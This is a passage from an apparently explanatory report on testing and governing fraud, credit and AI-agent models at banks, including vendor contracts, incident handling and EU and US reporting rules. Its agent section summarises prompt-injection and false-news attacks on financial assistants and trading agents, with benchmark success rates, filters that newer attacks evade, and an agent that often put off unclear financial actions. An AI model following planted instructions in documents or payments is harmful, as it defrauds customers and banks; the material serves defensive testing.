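The illustrative bank sends 1,000 test records to its device-risk vendor each day, and how much it learns depends on which records it chooses. If the vendor's update changes the scores of 0.3% of ordinary payments, a random sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the update affects only 0.03%, the chance is 26%. The bank should therefore choose about half of the records deliberately, with about 20 from each type of payment that matters to thieves, such as small petrol-station payments and purchases from new phones. It should also include records with scores close to the threshold at which its own decision changes.

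Suppose the vendor's daily updates to its list of suspicious devices normally change three of the 1,000 scores. If the changes are independent, an alarm set at ten or more changed scores would go off by chance about once every two and a half years. An update that altered 20 other scores would almost certainly trigger it. But a new device list can change many scores at once, so the bank should base the alarm threshold on several months of its own results.

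This test can show that the vendor's model has changed, but it can't reveal a weakness that existed when the bank first sent the records, because the model will keep producing the same wrong scores. A dishonest vendor, or an intruder in its systems, could also recognise the test records and return the expected scores. The bank can make this harder by resubmitting some genuine payments from the previous week, if the vendor's service allows it. It should also check the scores against outcomes. If the tenth of payments that the vendor scores as riskiest normally includes 60% of confirmed frauds, and that share falls to 45%, the score has become less useful, whatever the cause.

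The bank has to attack the vendor's model to look for weaknesses, and it usually needs the vendor's permission. Thousands of slightly altered queries look like an attempt to copy the model, so the vendor may block the account or claim a breach of contract. A vendor with many customers could reasonably object to every customer running separate tests. The vendor could instead pay an independent tester once a year and share the results, but the bank should ask which fields the tester could change and how many queries it made.

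The bank should settle these rights before it signs. DORA specifies terms that financial firms must include in contracts with technology suppliers, as Linklaters notes. For critical or important functions, these include rights of access, inspection and audit. They don't cover everything that matters for a model, so the bank could also ask for the following:

- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model version and lets the bank send test records to it during that time. For an urgent security fix, the vendor can install the fix first and tell the bank the same day.
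- **A version number with every score.** This lets the bank connect an unexpected result to a particular release.
- **Permission to attack the model.** The vendor provides a test copy and allows an agreed number of queries each quarter.
- **News of incidents.** The vendor tells the bank within 24 hours if someone has tampered with its model, data or software, even if it doesn't yet know the effect.
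- **A component list.** The vendor updates it with each release and names its own suppliers.

A large bank may get most of these terms, but a small lender may have to accept a standard contract. Participants at the Bank of England's February roundtables said AI vendors' uneven knowledge of financial firms' obligations slowed contract talks (Bank of England, 2026). Several suggested the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards. Until such standards exist, a lender that can't get notice of changes should rely more on its daily test records, which it can send without the vendor's help.

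The bank also needs a way to operate without the vendor. It can train a second fraud model that doesn't use the device-risk score and put it through the same release tests. Suppose this model catches 76% of frauds instead of 80%, which costs the bank an extra $12,000 a day. Using it for the two hours it might take to reach the vendor and find out what has changed would cost $1,000. If a corrupted score would let through another 200 frauds a day, at a cost of $60,000, switching after every unexplained change saves money on average when more than one in five of those changes is serious.

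Replacing a whole purchased model is harder. If the illustrative bank had to stop using a credit model it had bought, it would need 100 loan officers, each assessing 20 applications a day, to handle its 2,000 daily applications. It could instead keep a simple scorecard of its own, automatically approve only the safest applicants and ask the others to wait. It could also use a second vendor, but should first check whether both vendors buy their data from the same company.

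## Language models and AI agents in financial decisions

The fraud, credit and trading models described so far work mainly with numbers and fixed categories. Banks now also use language models, which read and write ordinary text. A language model might read a loan applicant's payslips and enter their income into the credit model, summarise a fraud alert for an investigator, or turn news into a buy or sell signal for a trading desk. Anyone who can write part of the text the model reads may be able to influence the decision.

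Some of these uses are already live. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes AI agents that detect fraud in contact centres and AI systems that help capital markets firms with research. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow*, agents are beginning to automate commercial lending and business underwriting.

### How much autonomy firms allow

In the Bank of England survey described earlier, 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT reports how many had deployed each kind:

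| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the Financial Times.

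In sharp contrast, a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap between the two surveys probably comes largely from how they define autonomy, since an agent that acts within preset rules could count as autonomous in one and not in the other. A bank should therefore record what each agent can do rather than whether it is called autonomous.

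Retail investors are less cautious. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts that let agents trade by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

The US model guidance excludes these systems, but the OCC's framework for examiners covers them. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are already asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

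### Attacks through documents, payments and news

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it has to read as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart, a weakness that prompt injection exploits. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026), the security firm Blue41 described a test on the AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and put an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed a convincing phishing message.

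Checks on numeric inputs would not detect this. The payment has a valid amount, date and account number, and one extra payment of two cents doesn't shift any distribution. The illustrative bank's fraud model doesn't take the description as an input.

Loan applicants have a similar opportunity, because they supply the documents that the model reads. No public study measures how often they use it, but *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that some job applicants do. Résumés from real hiring systems contained text that software can read but people can't see. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only false or padded content such as extra skills. The equivalent in lending would be a hidden line stating a higher salary, which a filter that searches documents for commands would miss.

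*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested laboratory attacks on language models through industrial paperwork, including procurement and customs forms. 65% of the 3,000 attacks succeeded, and those that falsified the content worked best.

The false news stories described earlier need no hidden instruction, since a trading agent's job is to act on news.

An agent with access to payments can do more damage. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives two banking examples. In one, planted text makes the agent pay a bill instead of making the transfer the customer asked for. In the other, the agent transfers money to the right person, but a false "correction" in the records changes the amount. A control that checks only which tool the agent used would miss the wrong amount.

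Assistants can also have ordinary software flaws. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a bank's chatbot that displayed payment references without sanitizing them, so code hidden in a reference could take over the customer's banking session. The bank quickly fixed the flaw. Conventional penetration tests should look for such flaws.

### Tests of financial agents

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest financial test so far, covers 31 simulated workflows, including loan approval, payments and money-laundering checks. It ran 856 attacks on each of ten models, most of them released in 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the agent actually broke a rule, for example by approving something it shouldn't have. The average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max.

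Success rates in the credit category were lower, from 2.7% to 41.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that lending has clearer rules than insurance, where agents have more discretion. The credit category also includes an insurance-claims task and a money-laundering task, so these figures are only approximate for lending.

A low average attack success rate can also hide many weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted over 93% of individual attacks, but at least one of eight techniques worked on 26% of the 107 weaknesses the test targeted. An attacker who can try several techniques is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who makes a single attempt. The attackers in this test addressed the agent directly, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks that hide instructions in documents.

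Yang and colleagues also tested programs that screen requests for attacks. The best detector, Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of honest requests. At those rates, if ten of the illustrative bank's 2,000 loan applications in a day contained an attack, the detector would catch about six and wrongly flag about 595 honest applications.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent read market data and news and decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks. An attack counted as successful if it changed the decision or the number of shares. Planted instructions succeeded 14% of the time, while false news and other misleading market information succeeded 62% of the time. A bank that tested only for planted instructions would miss the type of attack that succeeded more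 often.

The agent had one news feed and no way to check it, so a professional trading desk should be harder to fool. Wang and Saxena also found that a single false story had little average effect on profit when they replayed two months of prices. But each forced purchase used about 80% of the agent's available money. Separate software that limited each trade to 10% of that money would cut the exposure by about seven-eighths, even if the story still changed the agent's decision.

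### Whether newer models are safer

Wang and Saxena ran five of their strongest attacks on three OpenAI models, using five stocks. Two of the attacks were false reports of company events.

| Model | Released | False company reports | False technical indicators | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

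GPT-5 resisted false company reports better than GPT-4o but did worse on false indicators, so it did no better overall. In their other study, Wang and Saxena gave one fake headline to three newer models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three sold their whole position. A better model can detect that a claim contradicts other data it has, but it can't verify a new event from the story alone.

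Some newer models resist planted instructions well. In a public competition, 464 people made about 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. The safest and weakest models in *FinVault* both came out in 2025, which fits this finding and means a bank can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent safer.

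Testing a new model only against older attacks can also make it look safer than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, on banking and other tasks. A standard set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and adding a filter reduced that to zero. Newly generated attacks then got past the filter in 13.2% of banking cases. The filter also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

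Wording tasks precisely may protect a bank more than a filter does. *AutoDojo* reports that attacks on banking tasks with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded 67% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 14% of the time when the user specified everything. An instruction such as "Enter the monthly salary from this payslip" is safer than "process this application".

### Logs, permissions and human review

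Suppose the illustrative bank uses an agent to read the documents in its 2,000 daily loan applications and enter each applicant's income. The bank should log every source the agent reads, including the exact text the agent receives, because a person opening the document won't see hidden text. It should also log the versions of the model and its instructions, and every action the agent tries, with the amounts and recipients.

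The log should also include the descriptions of the agent's tools. PYMNTS explains that an attacker who can edit a tool's description can make the agent misuse its own access through an approved channel.

Ordinary software, not the language model, should compare each action with a permitted list before it runs:

| Action | Illustrative check |
|---|---|
| Open a document | It belongs to this application |
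| Enter an income | It is within 1% of the figure that a separate program reads from an image of the page |
| Write to the applicant | The message uses an approved template and goes to the address on file |
| Approve a loan or change the payout account | Always refused |

Without the income check, entering a false income would be a permitted action. The separate program reads an image, so it picks up only what is visible on the page, and a hidden salary would produce a mismatch. A forged payslip would pass, so the bank still needs to verify some incomes with employers. The list includes messages because the Bunq assistant did its damage through words, without moving any money.

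People should also review a random sample of applications. If hidden text changes the income in 1% of them, a reviewer who reviews 60 a day has a 45% chance of finding a case on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. The reviewer has to check the original documents, since the agent's summary may repeat the false figure.

Fraud summaries need a different check, because a misleading summary could persuade an investigator to mark a fraudulent transaction as genuine, and that label would then enter the training data. The bank could choose 100 of its 2,000 daily alerts at random and send them to investigators without a summary. Suppose that after 20 days investigators have confirmed fraud in 40% of the alerts without summaries but only 37% of those with them. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so staff should reread the summaries.

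### Suspending an agent's permissions

When the software refuses an action, it should freeze that application and pass it to a person. If it freezes three applications in an hour, it could stop the agent from entering data anywhere while still letting it read. Attackers might trigger this to create a backlog, so the bank needs enough staff to read the urgent documents themselves.

The switch must work without waiting for the language model, like the trading kill functions described earlier. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described such a switch. They also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off AI models or a procedure for reporting model failures.

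The same study simulated a market with 400 agents. One fake headline caused a crash in every run, because the agents all sold at once. The trading pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline, but automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the models prevented the crash. The agents held the same stock and reacted alike, so the simulation doesn't show how likely such a crash is.

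### Comparing one test with the next

The bank should rerun a fixed set of attacks whenever the model or its instructions change. The results are harder to compare than those of a fraud model, because a language model can give different answers to the same document. If a planted instruction works on 10% of readings, a single trial will miss it 90% of the time. Ten trials have a 65% chance of exposing it, and 29 trials have a 95% chance.

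Repeated trials on the same document are not independent evidence about other documents. Suppose a bank tests its agent with 100 attack documents, ten times each, and successful attacks rise from 40 to 70 out of 1,000 after an update. If the trials were independent, chance would almost never produce that increase. But all 30 extra successes might come from three documents that never worked before and now work every time. If each of the three was equally likely to become more or less effective, there would be a one in eight chance of all three becoming more effective. The bank should fix those three weaknesses, but it needs to test more documents to judge whether the update made the agent more vulnerable in general.

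Two of Wang and Saxena's false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten trials. They counted this as 15 results, not 150, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the success rate. They also repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack and saw no changes, so random variation could not explain their results. A bank should include the same no-attack control.

Small changes in the test can matter as much as a change of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the false stories that Wang and Saxena added at the end of the news and marked as adversarial, but 46% succeeded when the same stories appeared as ordinary headlines at the top. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent had often put off unclear financial actions. The bank should therefore record how many honest tasks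 the agent completes, as well as the attack results. It should also check that those tasks are possible, since *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) had to fix a banking test whose bill contained no payment details.

A vendor may change a model without changing its name, so the contract should give the bank a fixed version and notice of changes. When an update arrives, the bank can test the old and new versions on the same day, with the same documents, instructions and scoring program. It can follow the example of *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which records the exact identifier and access date of each of the 13 models it tests, keeps the original logs and scores every model in the same way. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old version, the bank can at least rescore the answers it stored from that version.

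As with the fraud model, the bank should also run new attacks every quarter and report their results separately.

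## Ranking, fixing and reporting a weakness

The illustrative bank's attack tests, alarms and vendor checks will find more weaknesses than its staff can fix at once. The bank has to decide which to fix first, how to limit the damage in the meantime, and whom to tell.

### Severity in money

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how an attack would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS works well for flaws in the software that runs a fraud model, but poorly for weaknesses in the model itself.

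Suppose a fraud model gives lower risk scores to payments at shops the cardholder has used before. A thief could use a stolen card to buy something for $2 from a grocery chain's website, wait a day, and then buy a $100 digital gift card there. The second payment would score below the threshold. CVSS version 3.1 rates this weakness 5.3, or "medium", because anyone on the internet can exploit it without a login and its effect on integrity is limited. The CVSS score would be the same whether the bank lost $500 a day or $5 million. Rating the effect on integrity "high" would raise the score to 7.5, but CVSS gives little guidance on which rating fits a wrong fraud score.

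A bank can estimate severity in money instead:

Severity = extra missed cases per day × average loss × days until detection

| Illustrative weakness | CVSS score | Extra missed cases a day | Average loss | Days until detection | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards, found through a monthly recall report | 5.3 | 200 | $100 | 45 | $900,000 |
| Gift cards, found through daily random review | 5.3 | 200 | $100 | 2 | $40,000 |
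| False incomes from a loan broker | 4.3 | 5 | $8,000 | 120 | $4.8 million |

Up to 40 days can pass before a monthly report covers any of the attack, and investigating takes another five, for a total of 45. The broker's attack has the lowest CVSS score because it requires a login, but it costs the most.

After detection, the bank should keep counting losses until it has stopped the attack. For a weakness that nobody has used, it can estimate the missed cases from an attack test and multiply the resulting loss by the chance that a thief finds the weakness before the bank fixes it. If that chance is 10%, the $900,000 becomes $90,000. The formula leaves out harm to customers, and it doesn't fit model extraction or privacy attacks. The bank has to judge those separately, for example by asking what a broker could do with a copy of the credit model.

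### Choosing a response

The bank has at least six ways to respond to the gift-card attack. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column is a rough judgement.

| Response | Time to start | Main side effect | How soon attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rule: an identity check for gift cards bought within three days of a card's first purchase at a shop | 2 hours | 410 genuine customers a day face an extra check | Days, because failed payments reveal the rule |
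| Lower threshold for gift cards only | 2 hours | 850 genuine payments a day wait for review | Days or weeks |
| Human review of payments that match the pattern | 1 day | 600 extra reviews a day, and slower payments | Weeks, because investigators may notice variations |
| Retraining | 1 to 2 weeks | Recall may fall for other kinds of fraud | Weeks or months |
| Return to an older model | 15 minutes, if rehearsed | 10 more missed frauds a day for each month of age | No need to adapt if the older version has the same weakness |
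| Suspension of the model in favour of fixed rules | 15 minutes | 300 more missed frauds a day, if the rules catch half of all fraud | Hours or days |

Suspending the model would cost $90,000 a day at the usual $300 per fraud, while the attack costs $20,000. Suspension makes sense when someone has tampered with the model and the bank can't trust any of its scores. Before returning to an older version, staff should use that version to rescore some of the known frauds, which takes minutes and shows whether the switch would help.

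Lowering the threshold for every payment requires changing only one setting, but it can add a very large number of payments to review. Suppose the bank would have to flag 20,000 more payments a day to catch 150 of the 200 gift-card frauds. Those payments would also include 100 of the larger frauds that the model normally misses.

| Illustrative day | Current threshold | Lower threshold for all payments |
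|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| Frauds caught | 800 | 1,050 |
| Precision | 40% | 4.8% |
| Investigators needed | 60 | 660 |
| Cost of reviews, at $4 each | $8,000 | $88,000 |

Lowering the threshold for all payments would cost the bank $80,000 more in reviews and prevent $45,000 of fraud. It would also interrupt 19,750 more genuine payments. If 1,000 of the additional payments reviewed are for gift cards, lowering the threshold only for gift cards would cost $4,000 and prevent $15,000 of fraud.

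The temporary rule is better still. It matches about 600 payments a day, including 190 of the 200 frauds, and an automatic check through the bank's app costs a few cents. Because thieves will learn to avoid the rule, the bank should use it to gain time for retraining and give it an expiry date. Without expiry dates, rules tend to accumulate, and staff forget why the bank is blocking certain kinds of customers.

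### Fixing a credit model without treating applicants unfairly

A cardholder who fails an identity check can usually try again within minutes, but a borrower who is refused a loan may lose a house or a car and won't know that the lender changed its rules that morning.

Suppose the illustrative bank finds that one broker's clients are inventing self-employment income. A manager proposes refusing every application that depends mainly on self-employment income, which would turn away 55 honest applicants and five dishonest ones a day. Checking all 60 incomes with tax records or bank statements, at $40 each, would cost $2,400 a day and could prevent most of the $40,000 daily loss.

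The proposed rule could also discriminate. Tested on last month's applications, it might refuse 3% of all applicants but 9% of those over 62. Regulation B bans lenders from treating applicants worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or, with some exceptions, age. Britain's Equality Act and EU equality law also apply, even during an attack. The law on neutral rules that affect one group more than another varies by jurisdiction and has been changing in the United States, so the bank should ask its lawyers before using such a rule. Blocking the postcodes where most of the broker's clients live would be riskier, since postcodes often correlate with race.

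Under Regulation B, an American lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must still give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policies or a low score isn't enough. "Unable to verify income" is an acceptable reason if the lender actually tried to verify it, which is another argument for checking incomes instead of refusing a whole group.

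In the EU, national laws under the new consumer credit directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. They let borrowers assessed by automated processing ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. The AI Act will add a separate right to an explanation.

If a bank returns to an older credit model, the program that writes refusal letters may still rank reasons according to the newer one, so applicants would get reasons that had little to do with the decision. The bank should restore the older versions of the model and the letter program together, and check some letters by hand.

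### One incident from alarm to closure

The gift-card attack begins on a Monday. On Tuesday afternoon, investigators find eight frauds among the 600 risky payments they check at random each day, compared with the usual three. Five of the eight are gift cards from the same grocery chain.

**Preserving evidence.** Before changing anything, staff copy the model file, its thresholds and software versions, the inputs and scores for each payment, and the card histories as they stood when the model scored each payment. They also save the fraud labels with every edit and turn off automatic log deletion. They store the copies where the fraud team can't alter them, since an insider might be involved. If staff kept only current card histories, later purchases would change the inputs and nobody could reproduce the original scores. Two hours later, the bank turns on the temporary rule.

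To find the cause, staff rerun the stored inputs on a protected copy of the model and get the same scores, so nobody has tampered with the live scoring program. The device-risk vendor's scores for the daily test records haven't changed either. Investigators contact cardholders and confirm 100 of the gift-card frauds. When they remove the earlier $2 purchase from each card's history, 92 of the 100 payments score above the threshold. When they remove another small purchase instead, as a control, only four score above it. The $2 purchase therefore explains most of the missed frauds. Versions of the model from before the attack behave the same way, so recent poisoning is an unlikely cause.

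Staff next add a $2 purchase to the histories of 200 ordinary frauds that the model had flagged. The model now misses 70 of them, or 35%, so the weakness isn't limited to gift cards. If every thief learned the trick, the bank would miss 280 more frauds a day and lose an extra $84,000 a day, about four times what the current attack costs. The quarterly tests hadn't revealed the weakness because testers altered single payments and never made a small purchase first.

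The developers correct the labels of the missed frauds and retrain the model so that it treats a shop as trusted only after a purchase there has gone undisputed for 30 days. Testers then repeat the original attack and try variations on 200 frauds that the developers haven't seen.

| Illustrative attack | Success against the model in use | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
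| One $2 purchase at the same shop | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Three small purchases at the same shop | 41% | 4% | 3% |
| One $2 purchase at another shop with the same owner | 30% | 24% | 5% |

The first repair stops the thieves' attack but fails against a simple variation, because the model also treats shops with the same owner as familiar. A bank that tested the repair against only the original attack would have released it. The version with the second repair passes the full release test and runs beside the old one for a week, with no drop in its recall of ordinary fraud. A thief could still evade the model by waiting 30 days after the first purchase, but the bank usually blocks a stolen card well before then.

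**Reviewing past decisions.** Staff search the previous 90 days for the same sequence of purchases and find 30 earlier frauds, probably trial runs. They refund customers who hadn't noticed, correct the labels and card histories, and unblock any genuine customers' cards that the bank blocked by mistake. In a credit incident, they would also reconsider applications refused under the temporary measures.

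**Closing the incident.** The bank releases the repaired model 12 days after turning on the rule. It leaves the rule running for two more weeks without acting on its results. During that time, the random checks find 44 frauds, close to the 42 expected. The bank then removes the rule and adds all three attacks to its release test. A validator, not the model owner, signs off on the closure.

The attack cost $40,000 in its first two days. While the rule was on, ten frauds a day still got through and cost about $12,000 more. Including the trial runs, the total is $55,000.

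### Which attacks the bank has to report

Four sets of rules matter most to a firm like the illustrative bank. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) gives the first DORA deadline below, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives those for high-risk AI. The American banking agencies set the 36-hour limit in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* summarises New York's triggers.

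| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | A major incident involving a financial firm's information technology | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the last update |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident caused directly or indirectly by a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
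| US banking agencies' rule | A computer-security incident that has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | An incident that the firm must report to another government body, that is likely to do material harm to its operations, or that puts ransomware on an important part of its systems | 72 hours after the firm determines that this has happened |

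An unexplained alarm doesn't start the American reporting deadlines, but DORA's 24-hour limit runs from when the bank becomes "aware" of an incident, which may be before it has decided how serious the incident is. If it classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision to report it.

The gift-card attack is a borderline case under DORA. An incident has to compromise the security of the firm's systems and harm its data or services, but these thieves used the payment system in the normal way. DORA also covers payment-related incidents that don't involve technology, so the bank should record why it does or doesn't count the attack. If it counts, the attack is major only if it affects a critical service and either involves malicious access that could lead to data loss or crosses at least two thresholds, such as lasting more than 24 hours or costing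 more than €100,000.

The attack lasted more than 24 hours but cost only $55,000, so it would probably not count as a major incident unless it crossed another threshold. If the bank had taken 45 days to notice, the $900,000 loss would have crossed the cost threshold too. Repeated small attacks by the same ring can also trigger a report, because recurring incidents can together count as one major incident, according to a copy of the reporting rules on Glama.

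Goodwin's *Thirty-Six Hour Breach Notification Rule Puts Banking Organizations on Notice* (2021) explains that a computer-security incident under the US federal rule must cause "actual harm" to an information system or the information in it. A few hundred frauds among a million payments probably wouldn't qualify, but an intruder altering the scoring program and forcing the bank to stop taking card payments clearly would. Vendors must tell their bank customers as soon as possible about incidents likely to disrupt services for four hours or more, according to Troutman Pepper (2021). The contract should also require notice of tampering, because a vendor whose corrupted fraud scores keep arriving on time might argue that nothing has been disrupted.

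If a firm under New York's regulation must report to another authority, that requirement can also trigger the 72-hour reporting duty. American banks may also have to file a suspicious activity report on the fraud itself, generally within 30 days of detecting it.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, on reporting serious incidents, should cover the bank's credit model but not its fraud model from December 2027. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the link between the system and the harm can be indirect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) includes a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment among its examples. Misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy can count as malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, but the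 duty to report applies only if there is also a serious outcome, such as a breach of fundamental rights.

Banks already report incidents under DORA, so Article 73 adds a duty only for incidents that affect fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A broker's attack that gets bad loans approved mainly harms the bank, so the bank wouldn't report it under Article 73. But if the bank responded with a rule that wrongly refused older applicants, it might have to report that.

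According to AFME (2025), a lobby group for financial markets, a bank that buys its credit model has to notify the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. AFME objects to this deadline because the provider then has 15 days to report. The short deadline makes some sense, since the provider may need to warn other lenders, but a bank can rarely establish in a day whether a credit refusal was discriminatory.

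Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation, if the change could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A bank that has built its own credit model should preserve an exact copy and notify the authority before retraining the model.

None of the four rules requires a firm to report an unused weakness just because a tester has found a way past a model. Under DORA, firms can voluntarily notify their supervisor of a significant cyber threat. A similar distinction applies to software makers. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Credit models may be one exception. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to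 people's rights must inform the authorities, even if no incident has occurred.

The bank needs evidence before it classifies a weakness as unexploited. It should search past decisions for the pattern and contact some of the customers involved. Because labels arrive late, it should repeat the search later and reconsider whether it has to report.

### Sharing findings with other firms

A fraud ring that succeeds at one bank will probably try others. Suppose a second bank faces the same gift-card attack and relies on a monthly recall report. Without a warning, it would lose $900,000. If the illustrative bank warned it on the third day and it added a rule that evening, it would lose about $60,000.

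The warning could also reach other thieves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it leaks and that someone then uses the method against a third bank for 45 days. The expected harm is $45,000, so the warning is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the second bank is already under attack. That is quite likely when a ring is active, but if only the bank's own testers have found the weakness, the chance may be close to zero, and a detailed warning could do more harm than good.

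Banks generally prefer to share threat information in private. Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, reports that banking groups want the SEC to drop its rule on disclosing breaches and want Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing. These positions are compatible because a public notice informs attackers as well as other banks. But investors have a reasonable claim to know about a material loss, and a company can disclose one without explaining how to repeat the attack. The sharing law lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, so a bank should check that the law's protections are in force before relying on them.

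In the EU, DORA explicitly allows financial firms to exchange threat information within trusted groups. They still have to follow data protection and competition law, so a warning shouldn't include customers' names or details of how a bank prices its loans.

A useful warning about the gift-card attack would describe the sequence of purchases, the kind of shop, the typical amounts and delays, and any devices the thieves used. Other banks don't need the illustrative bank's threshold, its model's inputs or its test program. Even confidential reports to regulators can leak. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) reports that American regulators have said, in an unenforceable memo, that they will tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the banks' data. A bank should therefore give regulators the facts they require and offer to show the exact attack method in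 person.

If the weakness is in a vendor's score or a shared software library, the bank should tell the supplier first and agree on a date for warning other users, perhaps 30 days later. If anyone starts exploiting the weakness before then, the bank should bring the date forward, because other users may already be losing money.
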